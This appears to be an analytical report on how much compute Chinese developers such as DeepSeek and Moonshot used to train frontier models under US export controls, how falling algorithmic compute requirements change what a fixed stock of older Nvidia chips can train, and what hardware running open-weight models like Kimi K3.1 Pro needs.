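DeepSeek trained R1 on problems with checkable answers. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, the company reported that this training took 198 hours on 512 H800s for an experimental version, R1-Zero, and 80 hours for R1 itself. Data preparation brought the total to about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5% of what V3 took. R1-Zero's score on competition maths problems rose from about 16% to more than 70%. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, reported that renting chips for its three weeks of training cost about $535,000. A few hundred H800s have been enough to add advanced reasoning to a strong base model.

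Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, of which each token uses 32 billion. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than V3. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) describes a cluster of H800s, with the model's layers split into 16 groups and each group's experts spread over 16 chips, so one copy of the model occupied 256 chips. If Moonshot got the same training speed per chip as DeepSeek, the run would have taken about 49 days on 2,048 H800s.

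Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, trained Ling-Plus to show that it could build a large model without the best chips. It estimated that using lower-grade hardware cut the cost of training on a trillion tokens from 6.35 million to 5.08 million yuan. But Ant did not name the chips, and press reports said that some were Chinese-made, so Ling-Plus is better evidence about weak chips in general than about old Nvidia ones.

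There is little public evidence of models trained on the H20. IFP thinks Tencent may have trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, using a cluster that was probably large enough to break an American rule on supercomputers. IFP estimates the rule's threshold at around 2,700 H20s. It infers this use of H20s from Tencent's publications, and Tencent has not disclosed how long the training took. At 40% of the BF16 peak, 10,000 H20s could pre-train V3 in about 65 days, and Nvidia sold nearly 1.5 million H20s. Most owners have probably reserved the chip for generating text.

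### What is known about DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

By 2026, the leading Chinese developers had become much less open about their hardware. The V3 report's abstract gives the GPU-hours used for training, but the V4 abstract does not.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | April 2026 (preview) | July 2026 |
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 49 billion | 104 billion |
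| Training tokens | 33 trillion | Not public |
| Pre-training compute | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens |
| Chips | Disputed | Not public; disputed |

V4-Pro's pre-training took about three times as much compute as V3's. DeepSeek judges that V4-Pro trails the best closed models in reasoning by about three to six months. A smaller version, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, which took another 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

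Two months before the release, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwells. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) adds that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and that the official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of them. The Information had published a similar account the previous December. According to Bloomberg's summary of it, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), companies installed Blackwells in data centres in countries where they were legal, waited for inspectors to approve the sites, then took the machines apart and shipped them to China. The Information's sources were anonymous, and the official offered no public evidence.

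The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports, however, that Huawei said its Ascend chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, and that DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Fortune (2026) reports more broadly that DeepSeek said it used Ascend chips to train the new model. The narrower claim is safer, because Huawei had every reason to claim as large a role as it could. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for most of the training and Ascend chips for part of Flash's.

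People sometimes confuse a later project with V4's original training. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that a team including Huawei used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to train V4-Pro further. The team started with weights DeepSeek had already published.

V4's design is also inconclusive. DeepSeek removed the limit on how many servers a token can visit, which might suggest faster links. But it also developed a finer-grained way to overlap communication with computation, which it says tolerates lower bandwidth, and tested this method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

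Wallstreetcn's Chinese analysis of Kimi K3's training, *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, notes that Moonshot has not published the type or number of chips used for the main run, the number of tokens, or the GPU-hours. Wallstreetcn guesses that the company had several thousand chips of the H800's generation or equivalent, but no large installation of Blackwell systems.

The White House says otherwise. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who wrote in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) also attributes the claim to the American government. Kratsios said only that training was the likely use, and owning or renting the chips does not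 establish that Moonshot used them for it.

In November, Bloomberg found financing documents that describe a $65 million deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with B300s, which are also Blackwell chips, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). The deal dates from August, after K3 came out, so these servers cannot have trained it. They would also make a small cluster of 256 chips, eight per server, with about the same BF16 throughput as 580 H800s.

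Kratsios also said that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, a practice called distillation. If so, some of K3's ability came from a model that Anthropic had trained on much better hardware, and K3 would be a poor guide to what Moonshot could train with its own chips alone.

### Could older chips have trained them?

Training V4-Pro and K3 may well not have required Blackwells. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek reached with V3, pre-training V4-Pro would have taken 33 days on 10,000 H800s. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, K3 would have required 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as GPT-4. At the same speed per chip, that would have taken 70 days on 10,000 H800s. Nvidia sold more than ten times that many H800s to China.

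Memory would not have prevented K3 from being trained on A100s or H800s. Its weights fill 5.6 TB in BF16, equal to the combined memory of about 70 of either chip, though training needs several times more to hold intermediate results and corrections to the weights. Wallstreetcn points out that in 2021 Nvidia ran training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s, and that model used every parameter for every token.

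Traffic is a more serious problem, and Moonshot found a way to limit it. K3 uses 16 experts per token where K2 used eight, which would normally double the data sent to them. Moonshot compressed each token's data from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it, so the total per layer stayed the same (8 × 7,168 = 16 × 3,584 = 57,344). K3 also has about 50% more layers, so total traffic per token still rose by about 50%, but without compression it would have roughly tripled.

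These calculations leave out failed runs, experiments and reinforcement learning, which may have taken more compute than the final pre-training run. A company with 10,000 H800s could probably have trained V4-Pro once it knew exactly what to build, but working that out would have taken longer on H800s than on Blackwells.

### How long companies expect their chips to last

The large internet companies have repeatedly told investors they have enough chips. In November 2023, a month after the H800 ban, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company's chip stockpile would last for at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that month that its reserves would support its model for another year or two. In May 2025, just after the US government stopped H20 sales, Lau again said Tencent had enough high-end chips for a few more generations.

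Lau's forecast barely shortened in 18 months, though executives have a reason to reassure shareholders and "generation" has no fixed length. The forecast held up partly because Tencent bought H20s during that time, and partly because training does not use chips up, so the forecast depends on how long they stay good enough. Lau said in 2025 that Tencent could get good results from smaller training clusters than people had once thought necessary.

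Smaller companies sound more worried. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after K3's launch because users had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026). That shortage was of chips for serving customers, not for training, but the company also wanted more Blackwells for its next model, which it planned to make much larger, according to Chen's *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026).

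### The dispute over what DeepSeek shows

When V3 and R1 came out, many observers concluded that export controls had failed. The controls were supposed to keep China from training leading models, and a small company had trained two of them on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply. Some also argued that scarcity had helped DeepSeek by forcing it to become efficient. That is hard to test because, although limited link speed plainly shaped V3's engineering, mixture of experts and FP8 save money on any chip. A company with plenty of H100s would have had good reason to use both techniques too.

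IFP thinks DeepSeek's success shows instead that the restrictions came too late. Nvidia could sell H800s for nearly seven months before the government blocked them. On this reading, nobody should have expected the ban to hold back V3, because DeepSeek already had the chips when the ban took effect. The harm to Chinese developers would come later, when American developers moved to larger clusters of better chips and Chinese developers could not follow.

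The delayed-effect reading explains V3 better, but the delay has been long. Moonshot released K2 21 months after the last legal H800 sale. K3 followed a year later, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places it very near the frontier at release, second only to Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work. If Moonshot trained K3 on old H800s, the ban on their sale had not put it far behind after almost three years. If it used Blackwells, the controls had failed to keep them from Moonshot. Neither possibility suggests that the controls were working as intended, although Chinese models might have been even better without them.

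The price of chips is good evidence that the controls hurt. Bloomberg estimated that the rent in the disputed Moonshot documents was about four and a half times the American rate. If the documents are genuine, somebody was willing to pay that premium even though China already had hundreds of thousands of older Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk argues that China may have plenty of compute for running models while a shortage of its best chips slows the training of new ones.

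A developer can have enough older chips to train a strong model and still be short of compute for its other work. The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 took less than two months on 2,048 chips. A developer that also wants to test a hundred ideas, train a larger model next year and serve millions of users needs far more, and this is the shortage companies complain about. Someone who wants only to reproduce a model of V3's level could do it with a small part of the stock of older chips, and DeepSeek has already published most of the method.

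## How falling compute requirements raise what a fixed stock can train

The training budgets calculated above are fixed amounts of arithmetic, but the model a developer can train on a given budget improves every year as model designs, training methods and data get better. Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute a capability needs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares a gain in efficiency to growth in the hardware fleet, and to an owner who cannot buy new chips, the gain would look like having more of them.

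Effective compute measures this effect by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If methods became ten times as efficient between July 2025 and July 2026, a run of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in July 2026 had an effective compute of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2025 terms. It should produce a model about as good as one trained on ten times as many chips a year earlier.

This multiplication treats better methods and more chips as interchangeable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that this is valid only if progress is scale-free, meaning that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Some of the most important improvements probably save different proportions at different scales.

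Owners of older chips benefit mainly from catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models of the day. Catch-up progress can be much faster because a follower, unlike the leading developer, knows that the capability is possible, can read what others have published, and can train on the outputs of the model it wants to match.

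### Two ways to measure the gain

One way to measure the fall in compute requirements is to pick a capability level, such as a score on a benchmark index, and find the first model that reached it. The researcher then lists every later model that reached the same level with less training compute than any before it. A line through these models on a graph of training compute against release date gives the yearly fall. If the lowest training compute for some level was 10²⁵ FLOP in one January and 10²⁴ FLOP in the next, the requirement fell by a factor of 10 in a year.

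This measures catch-up progress directly and makes few assumptions, but each line has only a handful of points, so the estimates can be badly wrong. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives an example in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, with around a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The difference is surely because xAI used far more compute on Grok 4 than it needed.

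The other method fits a formula to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit from extra compute and *b* is the quality of a model's methods and data. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, since Meta had trained the members of each family in the same way at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To hold capability constant while *b* rises by 0.297, the logarithm of compute must fall by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77. The compute itself then falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

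The weakest part of the estimate is *k*. Values from the three Llama families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which gave gains of 4× to 20× a year. A lower *k* gives a larger gain because extra chips then explain less of the improvement, and the formula attributes more of it to better methods.

### What the estimates say

The figure of "3× a year" comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. The paper used a formula in which errors fall as a model gets more parameters and more training text, and let each parameter and each word count for more each year. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which is 2.7× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar result for image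 recognition, a halving every 9 months.

That estimate is now mostly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training, and only the period before developers began training models to reason at length. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the estimate's lead author, now calls that assumption clearly false, and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for it might make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

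Work on more recent models mostly gives higher figures. In December 2025, Aaron Scher reported a median gain of 16× a year and a weighted average of about 60×, based on trend lines for models released between 2023 and 2025. The average is less trustworthy because one of the trend lines showed a gain of 30,000× a year. Scher's overall guess was 20× a year.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates progress shared by the whole field from the know-how of particular companies, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. A tenfold increase in compute raised a model's score by 0.789 on the paper's scale, and release in the last part of that period rather than the first raised it by 0.692. The later release therefore had the same effect as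 multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. The midpoints of the two parts are about 1.6 years apart, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.4 each year.

| Estimate | Models | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Formula | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2023–2025 | Formula | 6× | 1× to 50× |
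| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2023–2025 | Lines | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher (2025) | 2023–2025 | Lines | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× for the overall guess |
| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | 2022–2025 | Formula | 3.4×, shared progress only | Not given per year |
| Anson Ho (2026) | Review of earlier work | Judgement | About 10× | 2× to 50× |

Some of the ranges are 95% confidence intervals, those from Scher and from Anson Ho's review are 80% intervals, and the 2× to 400× range is just the spread between capability levels.

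Policy documents use different parts of this table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a gain of 2× to 6× a year from a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, uses 3× to 60×. The second range is better for catch-up progress since 2023 because it includes some of the gains from post-training.

Even 10× a year is hard to believe over long periods, as Anson Ho acknowledges. At that rate, methods would have become almost a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Companies may also train their models to do well on popular tests, which would inflate the estimate. The Rosetta Stone paper checked for this and found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers advertise, though the difference was not statistically significant.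 At the paper's value of *k*, that difference would correspond to a factor of about two in compute. If it built up over several years, it would be too small to explain the gap between 10× and 3× a year.

### Improvements that help large runs more

The 2024 study implied that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which improvements produced this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main ones from those years and measured how much compute each saved (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

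Few of the individual changes cut compute requirements by even a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7×, but a model with all of the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old baseline. Even with published estimates for improvements the experiments didn't cover, the total at small scale was less than 100×.

Much of the missing progress depends on scale. Until about 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time. The Transformer, which nearly all current models use in some form, processes a whole passage at once. In these experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The LSTM's errors fall more slowly as compute grows, so the gap widens.

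Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, gives the following breakdown:

| Change | Saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The second row covers a correction from 2022, when DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. That mistake also wasted a larger share of compute in larger runs. Together, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

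The 352× figure is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and it might have been smaller with a better-tuned LSTM. But if the explanation is right, some of the measured progress was growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a hypothetical series of identical Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with an LSTM, the series appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year, even though the algorithm stays the same.

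The owner of a fixed stock does not get this part of the measured progress. Switching to Transformers gave that owner a large one-off gain, but they bring no further gain without more chips. An efficiency trend measured among developers whose compute was growing about fourfold a year could therefore overstate progress for an owner whose compute is fixed.

### Whether a small cluster misses out

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from algorithms than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, total algorithmic progress might be only 20×, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period. But a run that small would take a single A100 only about a minute and a half at 40% utilisation. One server with eight A100s delivers 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, two thirds of the 2023 reference level, and the cluster of 2,048 H800s from the earlier example delivers over 500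 times that level. So practically any serious owner of older chips already gets most of the benefit of the Transformer. Such owners are at a disadvantage with future inventions that help only at, say, 10²⁷ FLOP.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that technical progress matters most below the frontier, which seems to contradict Gundlach's conclusion. They attribute 80% to 90% of the highest-scoring models' performance to the amount of compute. But the compute needed for modest capabilities fell sharply. A Google model that passed a score of 15% (after correction for guessing) in January 2023 took 10^23.1 FLOP. Later in their data, an Nvidia model called Minitron 4B passed the same level with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Even if spread over the whole period to March 2025, that is about 6× a year. When they included small developers, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold, though searching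 hundreds of models for the smallest one that passes a test is also likely to turn up flukes.

Gundlach and colleagues tested model designs and training methods, with the data held constant, and measured how well the models predicted text. Mertens and colleagues instead looked at test scores of finished models, whose developers could use any data and any help they could get from larger models. A small cluster can benefit most from data and outside help.

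Some owners would do better with these chips than others. In the breakdown by Mertens and colleagues, know-how particular to one company contributed about as much to the 50-fold saving as progress shared by the whole field. A team with only the shared part would have needed roughly one-eighth of the compute required in 2023, rather than one-fiftieth. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for release date and compute, a developer's models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

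### Better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of data and model design separately. They chose one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two. Over that period, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection was drawn from a much larger set of web pages, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

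Together, the two improvements gave a gain of 1.57× a year. This estimate is far below the others and is the closest thing to a measurement at a fixed budget. But the largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the tests were easy. Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also left out synthetic text, material from paid experts and post-training, where companies now put much of their effort.

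Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argued for the same conclusion from what companies were doing, and evidence from older models supports it. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply in an online debate, notes that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher used about a tenth of the compute that two later series of open models needed to reach the same score on a common-sense test. Nothing in Gopher's published design obviously explains the difference, but DeepMind had assembled its own training text, so data is a plausible explanation.

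Nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2, provides another check. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests this 600-fold saving might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from better data. The split is guesswork, but if the hardware figure is about right, the other three factors together cut the cost 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9× a year.

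Data is easy to copy, so an owner of old chips can download the best public collections, which have already been filtered. The gains from filtering can't continue indefinitely, though, because most of these collections are drawn from the same web archive.

### Borrowing from stronger models

Distillation, which the White House accused Moonshot of, involves a stronger model, the teacher, and a student that learns from its outputs. In the simplest version, the developer:

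1. collects a large number of questions or tasks;
2. has the teacher answer them, often with its reasoning written out;
3. throws away answers that are wrong or badly written;
4. trains the student to reproduce the rest.

A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word, which carry more information than the text alone.

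Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. Anson Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% of the teacher's training compute. Generating the teacher's output also takes little compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, and generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so 100 billion tokens take 2 × 49 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ ≈ 10²² FLOP. That is about 0.14% of the 2,048-chip cluster's budget, although chips run at much lower utilisation when generating text than when training.

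Most efficiency estimates count only the compute used to train the student, not the teacher. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the model behind the 50-fold saving, by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling the original into what remained. Training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens had taken about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly six times what Google's 2023 model took. Anyone who already had the larger model did save compute, but producing both models took more compute than training Google's.

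Distillation may also explain some of the differences between companies. Mertens and colleagues found Nvidia and Microsoft to be the most efficient of the large developers, each needing about 60 times less compute than small developers. Microsoft's Phi models, among its best known, were trained largely on synthetic text.

The share of overall catch-up progress that comes from distillation is harder to estimate. When the Rosetta Stone team added known distilled models to their data, their estimate fell slightly, from 6× to 5× a year. That suggests distillation is not the main cause, but companies seldom disclose it, so the original data probably included distilled models too.

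A student model can approach its teacher's abilities but does not normally get far beyond them by imitation. Someone with 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to match a model trained with 10²⁶, but only after somebody else has trained that model. The catch-up rates of 2023 to 2025 come from a period when stronger models appeared every few months. If the leading developers stopped training stronger models, or kept their best ones to themselves, owners of old chips could keep distilling the models already available, but after that they would lose this source of progress.

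A company that sells a model's answers over the internet can close the accounts of customers it suspects of distillation, but an open-weight teacher model stays available permanently. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Developers that spend so much less on compute have a strong reason to distill stronger models. A chip owner who has downloaded a strong open-weight model can also run it directly, so training a weaker copy is worthwhile only if they need a smaller or different model.

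### How long a fixed stock has to wait

These rates give a rough waiting time. Suppose a developer trains a model with *C* FLOP, and the compute needed to match it then falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years, matching it takes *C*/*g*ᵗ. A stock with a budget of *S* can do this once

*C*/*g*ᵗ = *S*, so *g*ᵗ = *C*/*S* and *t* = ln(*C*/*S*)/ln(*g*).

Training Grok 4 took *C* = 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 71 times the *S* = 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the cluster of 2,048 H800s can supply. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, the cluster could train a model as capable as Grok 4 after ln(71)/ln(3) ≈ 4.27/1.10 ≈ 3.9 years. The wait is 1.9 years at 10× a year and 1.0 year at 60×.

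The table repeats this for other budgets, always with 100 days of training. The 1.57× column uses the rate from Patel and Han's small experiments as a pessimistic case.

| Chips | Budget (FLOP) | 1.57× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server with eight A100s | 8.6 × 10²¹ | 24 years | 10 years | 4.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 2,048 H800s | 7 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 years | 3.9 years | 1.9 years | 1.0 year |
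| One large owner's main run | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| All H800s sold to China | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 years | 0.2 years | 0.1 years | Under a month |

The first row extrapolates the formula furthest. It assumes that methods can cut the compute needed for a frontier training run by a factor of 58,000, and nobody knows whether a model trained with so little compute could have the same abilities.

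Chips also fail while their owner waits. If a share *d* of the stock fails each year, the budget after *t* years is *S*(1 − *d*)ᵗ, and the waiting time becomes

*t* = ln(*C*/*S*)/ln(*g*(1 − *d*)).

The pessimistic failure rate of 9% a year lengthens the 2,048-chip cluster's wait from 3.9 years to 4.3 if efficiency improves 3× a year, and by about a month if it improves 10× a year. At 1.57× a year, the wait grows from 9.5 years to 12. Wear therefore adds much to the wait only if efficiency improves very slowly.

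Doubling the stock shortens the wait by only ln(2)/ln(*g*) years, which is about seven and a half months at 3× a year and under four months at 10×. The factor-of-two uncertainty in chip counts matters less than the uncertainty about *g*.

The choice of *C* makes a bigger difference. The formula assumes that the original developer used the best methods of the time, and Grok 4's developer evidently did not. GPT-5 got similar results with about a fifth of the compute, or 10²⁶ FLOP. With that figure as *C*, the 2,048 H800s would need 2.4 years at 3×, 1.2 years at 10× and 0.6 years at 60×.

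DeepSeek-V4-Pro offers a partial test. Its pre-training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 40% more than the cluster's 100-day budget, and it came out in April 2026, about eight and a half months after GPT-5. DeepSeek says it trailed the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning, which would put it at least level with GPT-5. A tenfold saving in compute over that time is a rate of about 27× a year. The true rate is probably lower, because this estimate leaves out V4-Pro's post-training. If post-training doubled its total compute, the rate would be about 10× a year. One model from an unusually skilled company isn't conclusive, and DeepSeek may have learned from stronger models. Still, for a capable team, two years looks much more realistic than four.

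### Whether AI is speeding up the gains

These waiting times all assume that *g* stays constant, but it may already have risen once. The Rosetta Stone team found that the capabilities of the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around when developers began training models to reason. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change, which developers could make only once, was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although reasoning models cost more to run.

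AI systems that help with research could have a more lasting effect. METR, which evaluates frontier models, examined this possibility at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

If efficiency gains came twice as fast, two years of progress would take one year. A gain of 3× a year would become 9×, 10× would become 100×, and every waiting time in the table would halve. But a company's models can improve faster without any change in *g*, for instance because it bought more chips. So faster improvement at one company would not by itself show that the compute needed for a fixed capability was falling faster.

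Figures on programming give some sign of a speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that research need not speed up as much as code output. If coding is half of a researcher's work and becomes instantaneous, the researcher gets at most twice as much done. A data shortage could also hold back progress, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that it would slow an AI-driven acceleration without stopping it.

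Owners of older chips can use AI for their own research, but a laboratory that is using all 2,048 of its H800s for a 100-day training run has none left to test the resulting ideas. It would have to rely on discoveries made elsewhere, and companies like Anthropic have little reason to publish theirs. Faster progress at those companies would reach the laboratory late, mostly through researchers who change jobs, rivals who publish similar methods, and the outputs of the companies' models.

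## Running open-weight frontier models on older chips

Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to train it, so they need far fewer chips. *The Closing Window* says that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model, but that a "few" can run it afterwards. Running the strongest open-weight model of December 2026 takes about 24 of the older chips.

### Whether a model fits

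A set of chips can run a model if their memory holds both the weights and the record of earlier text that the model uses for each new token:

*W* × *b* + *L* × *k* ≤ *M*

Here *W* is the number of parameters and *b* is the number of bytes per parameter. *L* is the total number of tokens in all current conversations, *k* is the size of the record for one token, and *M* is the available memory.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 has one trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits, or half a byte, each. A real 4-bit file is somewhat bigger because it also contains scale factors and usually keeps the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 bits. Adding 10% for this gives 550 GB. K2 uses DeepSeek's compact record, with 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 70 KB per token. The table also allows 9% for the software's working memory.

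| | Eight A100s (80 GB each) | Eight H20s (96 GB each) |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 768 GB |
| Working memory for software | 58 GB | 69 GB |
| Weights | 550 GB | 550 GB |
| Left for text | 32 GB | 149 GB |
| Tokens of text | 460,000 | 2.1 million |

Eight H20s are a practical machine for running a trillion-parameter model, while eight A100s are the bare minimum. The A100 server has room for about 110 conversations of 4,096 tokens each, and the H20 server for more than 500. But the simplest way of splitting a model among eight chips puts a copy of the text record on every chip, which divides both numbers by eight. Software can avoid this by copying some of the weights instead. The H20 server has room for that, but the A100 server may not. If the real file were more than 16% larger than 500 GB, it would not fit on the A100s.

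The strongest open-weight model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them per token. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. They take up about 5.6 TB in BF16 and 1.4 TB at 4 bits, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). With the same 10% added, the 4-bit version needs 1,540 GB. Two H20 servers have 1,536 GB in total, so the model needs three servers of either chip. At the average 2024 price of $12,200, 24 H20s cost about $290,000, not counting the rest of the servers.

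Smaller models need much less hardware. *Deploying DeepSeek‑V4‑Flash Locally on 2 × NVIDIA H20 (96 GB)*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, describes running V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek-V4, on a workstation with two H20s.

The number of chips a model needs depends as much on its number format as on its number of parameters. SGLang is a widely used open-source program for serving models. Its deployment guide, *DeepSeek-V3.1*, recommends running that 671-billion-parameter model on 32 A100s in BF16, 16 in INT8 or eight with 4-bit weights. For H20s, it recommends 16 in FP8 or eight with 4-bit weights.

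### The speed ceiling

For a single conversation, memory bandwidth sets an upper limit on speed. The chips have to read every active parameter once per token, so

tokens per second ≤ total memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter).

K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, which take up 16 GB at 4 bits. Eight A100s can read 16 TB per second, so they can generate at most 1,000 tokens per second. Eight H20s can read twice as much, so their limit is 2,000. K3.1 Pro requires reading 52 GB per token. If its layers are split evenly across its three servers, only one server's bandwidth is in use at any moment. The limit is then about 310 tokens per second on A100s and 615 on H20s.

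Real speeds are far lower. *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), a vendor's test of DeepSeek-V3.1 on one H20 server, measured 38 tokens per second for a single request, about 4% of the ceiling if the test used the official 8-bit weights. In the experiments described earlier, a single H100 running a small model used 27% of its bandwidth. Splitting a large model among eight chips also adds delay, because the chips must combine their partial results many times for every token.

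Operators recover much of this loss with speculative decoding. A small drafting model guesses the next several tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. The pass takes little longer than generating one token, so every correct guess saves time. If the full model rejects a guess, it supplies its own token and the drafting model starts again from there.

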